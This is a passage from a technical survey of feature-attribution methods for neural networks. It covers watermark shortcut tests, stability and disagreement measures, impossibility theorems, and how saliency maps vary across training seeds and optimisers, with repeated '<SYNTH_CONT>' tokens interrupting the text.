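
Researchers can also add a feature to the data and control whether it predicts the label. An attribution method fails if it gives the feature the same score whether or not the network learned to use it.

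Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran such a test on 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, with a translucent watermark as the planted feature. They trained convolutional networks under three conditions:

- **Confounded:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark, so it helps to predict the class.
- **Balanced:** half of each class has the watermark, so it doesn't.
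- **No watermark:** the network never sees it in training.

They trained 25 networks for each condition, using five splits of the data and five random starts. The next table gives the networks' performance as the percentage chance that a network rates a random dog photograph as more likely to show a dog than a random cat photograph. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
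|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks used the watermark as a shortcut, since their performance fell by 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the class. A user would hope to see this reliance in a heat map.

Clark and colleagues then took each test photograph with and without the watermark and applied five methods at their default settings. For each map, they divided the average absolute score inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that the two averages are equal. They computed the same ratio for an edge filter and for the image's brightness, two controls that use no network.

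The ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, in all three conditions. Clark and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained:

| Method | Watermark in the test image | Training condition, all three | Confounded against balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 31% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 11% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 10% | 2% |
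| LRP, ε rule | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ rule | 54% | 15% | 3% |
| Edge filter | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Raw image | 51% | 0% | 0% |

Deconvolution is closely related to guided backpropagation. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between the input and sampled baselines. The last column matters most. The watermark's score was consistently higher when it predicted the class, but the difference was very small. The watermark scored highest in networks trained on images without watermarks.

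The colour coding made a larger difference. The researchers repeated the experiment with dark pixels coded as high numbers and bright pixels as low ones, which leaves the pictures and the networks' performance essentially unchanged. The watermark now lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and LRP with the ε rule, and for integrated gradients in two of the three conditions. It still had a raised score under deconvolution and the αβ rule. The change is probably due to the zero baseline, which favours bright pixels under one coding and dark pixels under the other.

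A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. The confounded networks relied heavily on brightness, and their performance fell from 96.8 to 64.3 on balanced data. Yet for every method except deconvolution, the share of the score assigned to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was, whatever the network had learned.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution mostly reflects visually prominent features of the test image. This is a serious result for anyone who wants to find shortcuts, but it does not prove that the scores are unfaithful. The ratio compares the scores with the watermark's role in the training data, while faithfulness concerns the watermark's effect on the output. Networks trained without watermarks still responded to them, as the performance table shows a fall from 89.8 to 84.7 when watermarks appeared mostly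 on dogs. A balanced network may use the watermark as a suppressor, to subtract it from the fur behind it. The researchers reject this as the main explanation because the attribution scores were no lower in networks that had never had a chance to learn to do this.

Taking absolute values also discards the signs of the attributions, which might separate the two conditions where the sizes don't. The watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in a confounded network but not in a balanced one. The study covers one type of network at default settings, and tuned methods might do better.

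A more direct check is to erase the watermark from the image and compare the change in the logit with the watermark's total score. The benchmark with planted triggers described earlier comes closer to this check. Anyone who finds a bright patch on a heat map should also compute the edge filter's map for the same image. If the two maps look alike, the heat map is weak evidence that the network learned anything about that patch. The result is also a reason for caution when comparing optimisers, because the confounded and balanced networks probably differ more in what they use than two networks trained on the same data with different optimisers.

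### Changing the settings

Stability tests are easy to run. The user computes the attribution again after changing something that shouldn't matter, and the method fails if the result is noticeably different. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) varied the settings of seven methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. A new random seed alone changed a LIME explanation. In one photograph, the positive evidence for a flame grew with the size of the occlusion patch, and learned masks depended strongly on the blur radius and the number of optimisation steps. Changing some settings caused up to ten times as much variation in the explanations' accuracy scores as changing others. Averaging over the dataset hid this variation, so a method with a steady average score can still give unreliable explanations of single images.

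A new baseline or a larger patch should change the scores, because it changes what the method measures. The random seed and the number of samples affect only the quality of the estimate.

Bansal and colleagues also found that smoothing can hide real differences between networks. They compared an ordinary ResNet with one trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. Using more samples in SmoothGrad made the ordinary network's map up to about 1.4 times as similar to the other network's gradient map. With guided backpropagation, the average similarity rose from 0.239 to 0.377. Smoothing could therefore hide the differences that a researcher comparing optimisers wants to measure, so the researcher should also report the unsmoothed comparison.

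### Changing the input slightly

The usual test of stability to the input adds a little noise, or substitutes a similar example from the data, and measures how much the attribution changes. In the small network, the output at (0.34, 0.34) is 0.02 and the gradient is (2, 1), but at (0.33, 0.33) both are zero. Integrated gradients barely changes, from about (0.013, 0.007) to (0, 0). The gradient is correct at both points, so instability doesn't prove an error, but it is a reason not to treat a gradient as a summary of the surrounding region.

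The network can also cause large changes in an attribution map. Bansal and colleagues compared gradient maps of photographs before and after adding noise. The rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained networks as for ordinary ones. The formula was the same for both kinds of network, so the difference came from training.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that a robustness score should take the network's output into account. If a little noise changes the prediction, the explanation ought to change too, and a test that penalises this measures the network's weakness. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half the time with noise of at most 0.05 per pixel and 85% of the time with noise of 0.06, though the images still looked similar.

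They count two inputs as similar only if they are close together and the logits of the predicted class are also close:

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

The score is the average distance between the attribution for an input x and the attributions for similar inputs, so lower is better. The method finds these inputs by training a small image generator for each x, which takes 46 seconds for a small photograph and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

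They tested the score on pairs of networks, one well trained and one stopped after one or two passes through the data. On handwritten digits, for example, the accuracies were 99.1% and 69.0%. An older sensitivity measure ranked the attribution methods differently for the two networks. On small colour photographs, it ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the other. The new score gave the same ranking for both networks.

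A consistent ranking is useful, but it isn't necessarily right. Two inputs can get the same logit for different reasons. The small network outputs 2 at both (1, 1) and (1.5, 0), and integrated gradients rightly gives (4/3, 2/3) for the first and (2, 0) for the second. The limit on distance makes such cases rarer but doesn't exclude them. The experiments also allowed logits to differ by as much as 5. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 divides the odds of the class by about 150, so logits counted as "similar" can reflect large differences in confidence.

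The argument for looking at the network's output still holds, especially when comparing training runs. If one optimiser produces a network whose predictions are more sensitive to noise than those of a network trained with another, the first network's attributions will probably look less stable under the older measures, even if the attribution method works equally well on both.

Evaluators also have to weigh stability against the other tests. A method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable but uninformative. In a milder case, Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable and more faithful.

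### A method that passes everything

On the small network, gradient times input gives (2, 1), integrated gradients gives (4/3, 2/3) and the Shapley value gives (1.5, 0.5). All three change when the weights change, get the best possible deletion and insertion areas, and are stable around (1, 1). But the two gradient methods attribute a third of the total to x2, while the Shapley value attributes a quarter. None of these tests can resolve this difference, because each method correctly computes its own definition.

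Passing these tests supports a narrower claim, that the scores depend on what the network learned and that removing the highest-ranked features changes its output more than removing random ones. That can be enough for choosing which parts of an image to examine next, but not for reading the scores as exact shares. Sarpong and Commey also point out that a method can pass the randomisation checks and still be uninformative for the task at hand. Most of the results are averages, so an explanation used to decide something about one patient needs its own check, such as removing the top few features from that patient's record and running the network again.

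Training affects how noisy a network's gradients are and how the network reacts to masked inputs, so the same attribution method may be faithful for a network trained with SGD and less so for one trained with AdamW. A study that compares the two networks should therefore run the deletion and stability tests on each. If the method does much worse on one network, a difference between the attributions may come from the method's errors rather than from which parts of the input the networks use.

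## When methods disagree

At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0) where the method needs one, the small network has three different attributions, and each is the correct answer to some question:

| Scores of x1, x2 | Method | Question |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Occlusion | How far does the output fall if this feature alone returns to 0? |
| (2, 1) | Gradient times input, relevance propagation with the basic rule | What would each feature contribute if the slopes at (1, 1) held all the way to 0? |
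| (4/3, 2/3) | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | How does the rise of 2 divide if both features move from 0 to 1 together? |
| (1.5, 0.5) | Shapley value | How much does each feature add, averaged over both orders of adding them? |
| (1.5, 0.5) | Equal-weight linear fit | How much does each feature add, averaged over the other being absent and present? |

The scores mislead only when someone uses them to answer a question other than the one the method addresses. Removing x2 lowers the output by 1, so a Shapley value of 0.5 understates the loss by half. The scores (2, 1) don't divide the total of 2 between the inputs, because they add up to 3. None of the methods gives the effect of adding x2 alone to the baseline, which is 0.

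### Measuring agreement

All three attributions put x1 first and give both features positive scores, so a measure based on ranks or signs would show perfect agreement. Four features are enough to show how the usual measures differ:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Method 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Ranked by absolute size, the order is a, b, c, d for Method 1 and a, c, d, b for Method 2.

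- **Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-ranked features that both lists contain. For k = 3 the lists share a and c, so the overlap is 2/3.
- **Rank agreement** counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Only a does, which gives 1/3.
- **Sign agreement** counts a shared feature only if its sign is the same. Again only a qualifies, which gives 1/3.
- **Rank correlation** is 1 − 6·Σδ²/(d(d² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and d is the number of features. The differences are 0, 2, 1 and 1, so the correlation is 0.4. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1.
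- **Pairwise rank agreement** is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, here 4 out of 6.

Top-k overlap needs to be compared with what chance would produce. Two random rankings of d features share, on average, a fraction k/d of their top k. That fraction is 0.75 here, so an overlap of 2/3 is no sign of agreement.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based measures like these on interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 had met conflicting explanations in their work, and 24 thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four kinds of data:

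| Data | Models | Agreement between methods |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 4,937 criminal defendants, 7 features | Logistic regression, neural network, two tree models | For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some defendants |
| German Credit: 1,000 loan applicants, 20 features | The same four types | Often lower than on COMPAS |
| AG News: sentences from news articles | A recurrent network | Rank agreement on the top 11 words mostly below 0.1 |
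| Photographs | ResNet-18 | Rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP on image segments, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on pixels |

Much of the pattern of agreement follows from how the methods are defined. The gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but pairs that crossed these two groups agreed poorly. Only the second group multiplies gradients by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline, which can change the ranking of features even in a linear model. Sarpong and Commey remark that it would be strange if the gradient and KernelSHAP did agree. Sampling noise is not the main cause of the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the scores to settle.

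One of the COMPAS measures is also nearly useless. It compares the top five of only seven features, and any two such sets share at least three, so the overlap can't fall below 0.6. It averages 0.71 by chance, yet the paper treats anything under 0.75 as real disagreement. The evidence from ranks and signs is stronger.

Methods still disagree in more recent work. Deng and colleagues show nine methods giving visibly different maps for one photograph of a bird. They infer that some of the methods must be unfaithful, but this assumes that only one faithful attribution exists, which the small network gives us reason to doubt. Noise can also add to the disagreement. Hwang and colleagues found in 2026 that repeated SHAP runs on the same model often produced different top features.

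Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half of them from the earlier interviews, to choose between pairs of explanations selected because they disagreed strongly. Participants who saw a conflict chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, about another third were that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear approach and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

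Choosing by intuition is the worst of these habits. People often compute attributions to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, and preferring explanations that look sensible hides the cases where it does.

### One network, several neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, trace the disagreement to a common source. They show that eight methods, including all six in the study above, fit a linear function g to the network f around the input x:

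g* = argmin over linear g of E_ξ[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, whose distribution defines the neighbourhood, and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP remove features and match the network's outputs. The gradient methods match its gradients instead. The plain gradient does this at x, SmoothGrad at noisy copies of x, and integrated gradients along the line from zero to x. Gradient times input uses only the end of that line next to x. The eighth method, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that uses Gaussian noise instead of masks. DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM don't fit this framework.

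In the small network, the gradients along that line average (4/3, 2/3), which is the integrated gradients result. This average is the constant vector with the smallest mean squared distance from those gradients.

Each attribution, with a suitable constant added, also predicts the network's output on the four masked inputs:

| | Neither present | x1 only | x2 only | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
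| Network | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 1), constant −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (4/3, 2/3), constant 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Shapley (1.5, 0.5), constant 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Equal-weight fit (1.5, 0.5), constant −0.25 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

The scores (2, 1) are exact when at most one feature is missing and off by 1 when both are. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value match the network at the baseline and the input, as completeness requires, but not when exactly one feature is missing. The equal-weight fit is never exact, but no linear function has a smaller maximum error on these four inputs.

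Han and colleagues generalise this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any function in the class G of simple models can achieve when approximating f. However accurate an explanation from G is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d(f, G). This follows almost directly from the definition, since every function in G must have an error that large somewhere. The theorem doesn't show that this other neighbourhood matters to anybody.

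Their experiments help to explain why the choice of replacement can change which method a deletion test ranks first. For a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features, integrated gradients, gradient times input and the masking methods did best when the test replaced features with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added Gaussian noise. The methods that did best on each test were those whose neighbourhood resembled the test's own, so neither test can settle a disagreement between the two groups.

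Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that returns the weights when it explains a linear model. For continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this, while the other methods return each weight times the feature's value. The criterion seems too strict, because weight times value correctly answers how much a feature contributed relative to zero. Their sine example is a better argument against masking. If the output is sin(w·x) and w·x is a multiple of π, the output is 0 both at x and after masking, so the feature scores 0 even though the output varies in between.

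### The impossibility theorem

People often go beyond what an attribution measures and read a positive score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing for a large group of methods, which have two properties:

- **Complete:** the method satisfies completeness, with the average output E[f(X)] over a baseline distribution as the output at the baseline.
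- **Linear:** if f is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = Σ_j f_j(x_j), the score of feature j is the score it would get from f_j alone. This is not the same as the linearity axiom for integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal absence have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover conditional absence, though the researchers expect a similar result.

Fix an input x, a feature j and a distance δ. The user wants to know how the output behaves as feature j moves within δ of its current value while the other features stay fixed. There are two candidate behaviours, g₀ and g₁, such as rising and falling. The theorem makes two assumptions:

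1. Feature j can take values on both sides beyond the interval from x_j − δ to x_j + δ, and the baseline distribution puts some probability on those outside values. A baseline of zero usually meets this condition.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the interval, whatever the other features are, and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this when g₀ and g₁ are themselves piecewise linear.

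The user sees only the attribution and applies any decision rule to it, possibly a random one. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that follow g₀, that the user decides correctly. Sensitivity is the same for models that follow g₁. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip, with both at 0.5, already reaches this limit.

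An example with one feature shows why. Let f(t) = t and h(t) = 3t − 4·max(0, t − ½), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But near t = 1, raising t raises f and lowers h. The general proof changes the function outside an interval around the input to give the score any chosen value, while keeping the behaviour inside the interval the same.

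The theorem therefore means that we can't infer from a positive score alone that raising the feature will raise the output, or from a score of zero alone that the output ignores the feature, though both inferences are common. The scores can still be correct as shares of a total. The two properties are also compatible, since SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties, which is a different claim.

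### How far the theorem reaches

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the example, the gradient is 1 for one function and −1 for the other, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always use the gradient to determine whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, but models aren't trained to mislead the user. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection with one average-case result. For functions a·tⁿ − t with a random a, and a suitable baseline that averages zero, a complete and linear score at t = 1 differs in sign from the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

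They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The test of direction is harder on integrated gradients than necessary. In a linear model the score is w_j·(x_j − x′_j), which has the same sign as the weight w_j only if the feature is above its baseline. The researchers took a higher score as evidence that raising the feature helps, without checking whether the feature was above its baseline. Even in a linear model, this rule would fail for roughly half of all values if the baseline were the mean, but not if it were each feature's minimum, which generally worked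 better in their experiments. Dividing the score by x_j − x′_j first would have been a fairer test, although the theorem covers that rule too.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more broadly whether an explanation narrows down how a model might predict on other inputs. They call an explanation informative if, for some random samples of inputs, it rules out predictions that the model's output at x alone would allow. The gradient also fails this test, even for functions whose slope is limited, because a function can have any slope at x and still take the same values at every sampled point. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope changes.

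SHAP is uninformative for decision trees unless their depth is limited. It is also uninformative for sums of single-feature trees of unlimited depth, even though it recovers each feature's contribution exactly in these models. For example, the contribution of an age of 41 can't be inferred from that of an age of 40 if the function can jump anywhere.

These negative results depend on what the user knows about the model. A trained network is probably smoother than the worst-case function that a network of its size can represent, but anyone who relies on this should measure the smoothness, for example by checking how fast the gradient changes around x. In a comparison, each network should be measured separately.

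### Choosing a method from the question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output changes at most L times as fast as the feature, and the task is to detect a rise of at least ε within a distance δ. If the rise peaks well inside that range, running the model on a random value from the range has a chance of at least 2ε/(Lδ) of detecting it. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that chance is at least 0.4, so five runs detect the rise with a probability of at least 92%. If the peak is at the end of the range, the chance per run can be half that, and the probability for five runs may be only 67%.

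The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%, and a peak in a corner of the region would take far more. Direct queries therefore suit specific questions about a few features. The choice of method follows from the question:

- **What happens if this feature changes by a given amount?** Make the change and run the network. This needs no attribution.
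- **Which features is the output most sensitive to at this input?** Use the gradient for tiny changes and SmoothGrad for changes about the size of its noise.
- **What does the prediction lose without this feature?** Use occlusion, and also remove features in pairs in case one can substitute for another.
- **How does the difference from a reference divide among the features?** Use a complete method. Integrated gradients makes sense if the values between baseline and input do, as with temperatures. The Shapley value suits features that are either present or absent, such as words.
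- **How does the evidence pass through the layers?** Use relevance propagation.

Disagreement between methods that divide a difference among features can be useful. If a model is a sum of single-feature functions, completeness and linearity fix every score at f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value must then agree if they use the same baseline, so any gap beyond numerical error proves that features interact. In the small network the gap is 1/6 per feature, and it comes from the 1 that x2 adds only when x1 is present. Such features can be scored as a group, which needs no rule for dividing the interaction. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues for grouped attributions from its own impossibility result, which needs only a single group of correlated features.

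Before calling a disagreement real, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, comparing their baselines and definitions of absence, and measuring each method's approximation error with a larger budget. Their reporting checklist, from July 2026, has ten items. Here it is for the small network's Shapley values:

| Item | Entry for the scores (1.5, 0.5) |
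|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | max(0, 2·x1 + x2 − 1), raw output at (1, 1) |
| 2. Features and display | Two numbers, signed scores, no rescaling |
| 3. Baseline | (0, 0) |
| 4. Meaning of absence | Single reference |
| 5. Path or sampling design | Both orders of the two features |
| 6. Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | Exact, no random seed |
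| 8. Sanity check | With weights 0.5 and 1.5 and no bias, the scores become (0.5, 1.5) |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Deletion area 0.5, the lower of the two possible; raising x1 to 1.1 gives (1.7, 0.5) |
| 10. Known failure modes | The masked inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) may never occur in real data |

The checklist leaves out the purpose of the scores. An entry such as "to decide which of two measurements to stop collecting" should come before the other ten. For that purpose, the relevant figures for this input are the losses of 2 and 1 from occlusion, and the table above would describe the wrong method no matter how complete it was.

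## How explanations change from one training run to another

Training the same network twice usually produces two different functions, so one attribution method can produce different attributions for the same input. Anyone comparing optimisers has to measure this variation first, because the attributions of a network trained with SGD and one trained with Adam may differ no more than those of two networks trained with SGD.

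Let f(x1, x2) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 be trained to output x1 on data where x2 always equals x1. Any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions. Because the inputs are equal, the loss has the same gradient for both weights, so each SGD step changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at (0.6, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.2), and one that starts at (0, 0.6) ends at (0.2, 0.8). At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both return these weights. The two networks agree on every example in the data but rank the features in opposite orders, and each attribution is correct for its own network.

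Adam would end at the same weights, because two weights with identical gradients also get identical steps. The final weights here depend on the initial weights, not on the optimiser or the order of the data, though weight decay would slowly pull the two weights together. A researcher who trained the first network with SGD and the second with Adam might still conclude that the two optimisers lead networks to rely on different features.

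### Can a classifier tell two runs apart?

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested whether a simple classifier could tell which run an explanation came from. For two runs a and b of the same architecture, they computed attributions for the same images and trained a logistic regression to name the run behind each one. If M_ab is its accuracy in cross-validation, the consistency over α pairs of runs is

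C = 1 − (1/α) · Σ 2·|M_ab − 0.5|

A classifier that can only guess has an accuracy of 0.5, which gives a consistency of 1. One that is always right gives 0.

Their medical test used 77,483 chest X-rays, 47.2% of which were labelled as showing oedema, a build-up of fluid. They repeatedly fine-tuned a pretrained network, DenseNet-121, changing only the random seed or the order of the training images. The network's accuracy stayed close to 76%, but the consistency of its SHAP explanations was only 33%, which corresponds to a classifier that correctly identifies which run produced an explanation about 83% of the time. The consistency of its integrated gradients explanations was 17%.

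Watson and colleagues contrast the 33% with 94% for kernel methods, but the 94% comes from a support vector machine trained on handwritten digits, not X-rays. Single neural networks scored between 0% and 7% on the digits, so the gap is even wider when the data are the same. The support vector machine's result is unsurprising, because training it is a convex problem. The best solution doesn't depend on the starting point, so a new seed changes almost nothing.

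The consistency measure is sensitive to very small differences. Suppose two runs produce linear networks whose gradients are (2, 1) and (2.02, 1.01) at every input. A classifier can tell the two gradients apart every time, so the consistency is 0, even though the scores differ by only 1% and the rankings are identical. Low consistency therefore means that two runs differ systematically, but a person looking at the two heat maps might still read them the same way.

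The researchers concluded that the inconsistency came from the networks rather than the attribution methods, because it correlated only weakly with two measures of explanation quality (0.4 and −0.3 for consistency). In networks trained on the digits with different seeds, the final layers were similar, but a middle convolutional layer differed considerably. This fits the two-weight example, where different internal solutions produce the same predictions.

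### Signal and noise over 30 networks

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured the size of the variation. They trained 30 networks with different seeds, computed the map for the same photograph with each, and compared the average map μ with the pixels' standard deviations σ across networks:

r = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

A ratio below 1 means that the variation between runs is larger than what the runs have in common. The ratio also gives a rough idea of how similar two maps are. The maps of two independent runs have an expected product of ‖μ‖² and an expected squared length of ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², so their cosine similarity is about r²/(1 + r²). These are the results on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with the similarity worked out from the ResNet18 column:

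| Method | r, ResNet18 | r, ResNet101 | Approximate similarity of two ResNet18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 | 1.253 | 0.58 |
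| Grad-CAM, late layer | 2.363 | 3.171 | 0.85 |

The comparison favours Grad-CAM, which looks far more stable than the other methods. Its maps are coarse and have no negative scores, so scores from different runs can't cancel out when averaged. A method that returned random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would reach a ratio of about 1.7 without using the network. SHAP's low ratio may also be partly due to noise from its own sampling.

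Different networks may use different features, so Woerl and colleagues don't treat the variation as proof that the maps are wrong. If they do, each map is accurate for its own network but incomplete as an account of the data. In smaller experiments on pictures of clothing, deeper networks were noisier and wider ones less noisy, and adding ReLUs caused the largest drop in the ratio.

Their remedy is to average the maps of many networks. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks raise it about 5.5 times. The average describes what a training procedure typically produces, which is what a comparison of optimisers needs, but it no longer explains any single network. Summaries over many images may also vary less between training runs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) scores image regions and correlates these scores between models over a whole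 dataset. Most of its correlations stayed stable across training seeds, even though single attribution maps can vary.

### Initial weights, data order and dropout

A random seed usually controls several things at once. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three of them:

- the initial weights
- the order of the training examples
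- dropout, which switches off random units during training

For each combination of five datasets and four batch sizes, they trained four pools of 100 networks, or 8,000 networks in total. In three of the pools, they varied one source and fixed the other two. In the fourth, they varied all three. Three of the datasets were tables, for which they used networks with two hidden layers. The other two, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, contained small images, for which they used ResNet-20.

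The comparison used plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and relevance propagation, and measured agreement by the overlap of the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of features. It was stricter than most because it included a pair of networks only if both were close to the best accuracy in their pool (within 0.1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the analysis) and both predicted the same class for the input. The remaining disagreement therefore can't come from a poorly trained network or from explaining two different classes.

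On the tabular data, varying the initial weights generally lowered agreement between explanations the most, and varying everything at once had much the same effect. Explanations agreed more when the networks differed only in data order or dropout. On the image data, the effects of the three sources differed much less. All four attribution methods showed the same general pattern.

Results on images may differ from those on tables because convolutional networks learn similar low-level patterns from any starting point, but the experiments can't test this because no architecture was trained on both kinds of data. Apicella and colleagues also suggest that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 features. That seems wrong for the average overlap expected by chance, which is 10% regardless of the number of features. Having more features only makes the overlap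 vary less around that value.

Woerl and colleagues likewise found that initial weights account for only part of the variation on images. Giving every ResNet18 the same initial weights raised the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient from 0.694 to 0.830, which corresponds to a rise in similarity between two runs from about 0.33 to 0.41. Most of the disagreement remained, so comparing two optimisers still requires repeated runs, even when both start from the same weights.

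Explanations also vary between training runs on small biological datasets. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, trained networks on 60 or 120 samples of cells, most of them infected with influenza, with thousands of measured molecules per sample. They used Adam on all the training data at every step, so the order of the data had no effect. The SHAP rankings of the molecules were still sensitive to the random initial weights, which matters when a laboratory uses such a ranking to choose molecules to study.

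The pools of 100 networks are close to the baseline that an optimiser study needs, but Apicella and colleagues trained every network with SGD. They list the optimiser's dynamics as future work.

### Smoothing and stability bounds

Smoothing can make two runs look more alike. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, analyse how much a map can change when one of the n training examples changes. They assume that SGD runs for T steps with a step size of at most c/t at step t. If the loss changes at a rate of at most L as the weights change, and its gradient at a rate of at most β, the stability error of the plain gradient map is at most

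(1 + βc)/(n − 1) · (2cL)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)) · Γ

where Γ depends on the sizes of the network's weights and inputs. If βc = 1, for example, the bound is proportional to √T/(n − 1). Doubling the training data roughly halves it, and training for four times as many steps doubles it.

For SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation σ, the bound also contains a factor proportional to (1/σ)^(1/(βc+1)). When βc = 1, quadrupling σ halves this factor. More smoothing therefore makes the map more stable, but also a less accurate account of the gradient at x. The smoothed map differs from the original gradient map by at most an amount proportional to σ·√m for an image with m pixel values.

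These results give upper limits on the effect of changing one training example, and those limits may be far above the real variation, so they can't be used to predict how much the maps from two seeds will differ. For ordinary SGD, the results also require smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU networks unless SGD optimises a loss averaged over small random changes to the weights. There is no corresponding limit for Adam, and even if there were, a smaller upper limit for one optimiser wouldn't prove that its maps vary less.

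Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each network's map. They measured overlap as the number of pixels in both selections divided by the number in at least one. For the plain gradient, the overlap was 0.061, or about 58 shared pixels, and smoothing doubled it to 0.122, or about 109 pixels. For integrated gradients, smoothing raised it from 0.085 to 0.163. Two random selections of this size would share only about five pixels, so the overlap is above chance, but most of the top pixels differ even after smoothing.

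Two pretrained ResNet50 networks with different training recipes scored 0.050 before smoothing and 0.092 after. The first figure is only slightly below the 0.061 for two networks trained in the same way on different photographs. The pairs aren't strictly comparable, but someone who saw only the 0.050 could easily blame the recipe for the disagreement, even though most of it occurs when the recipe stays the same.

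### Adam and SGD without a baseline

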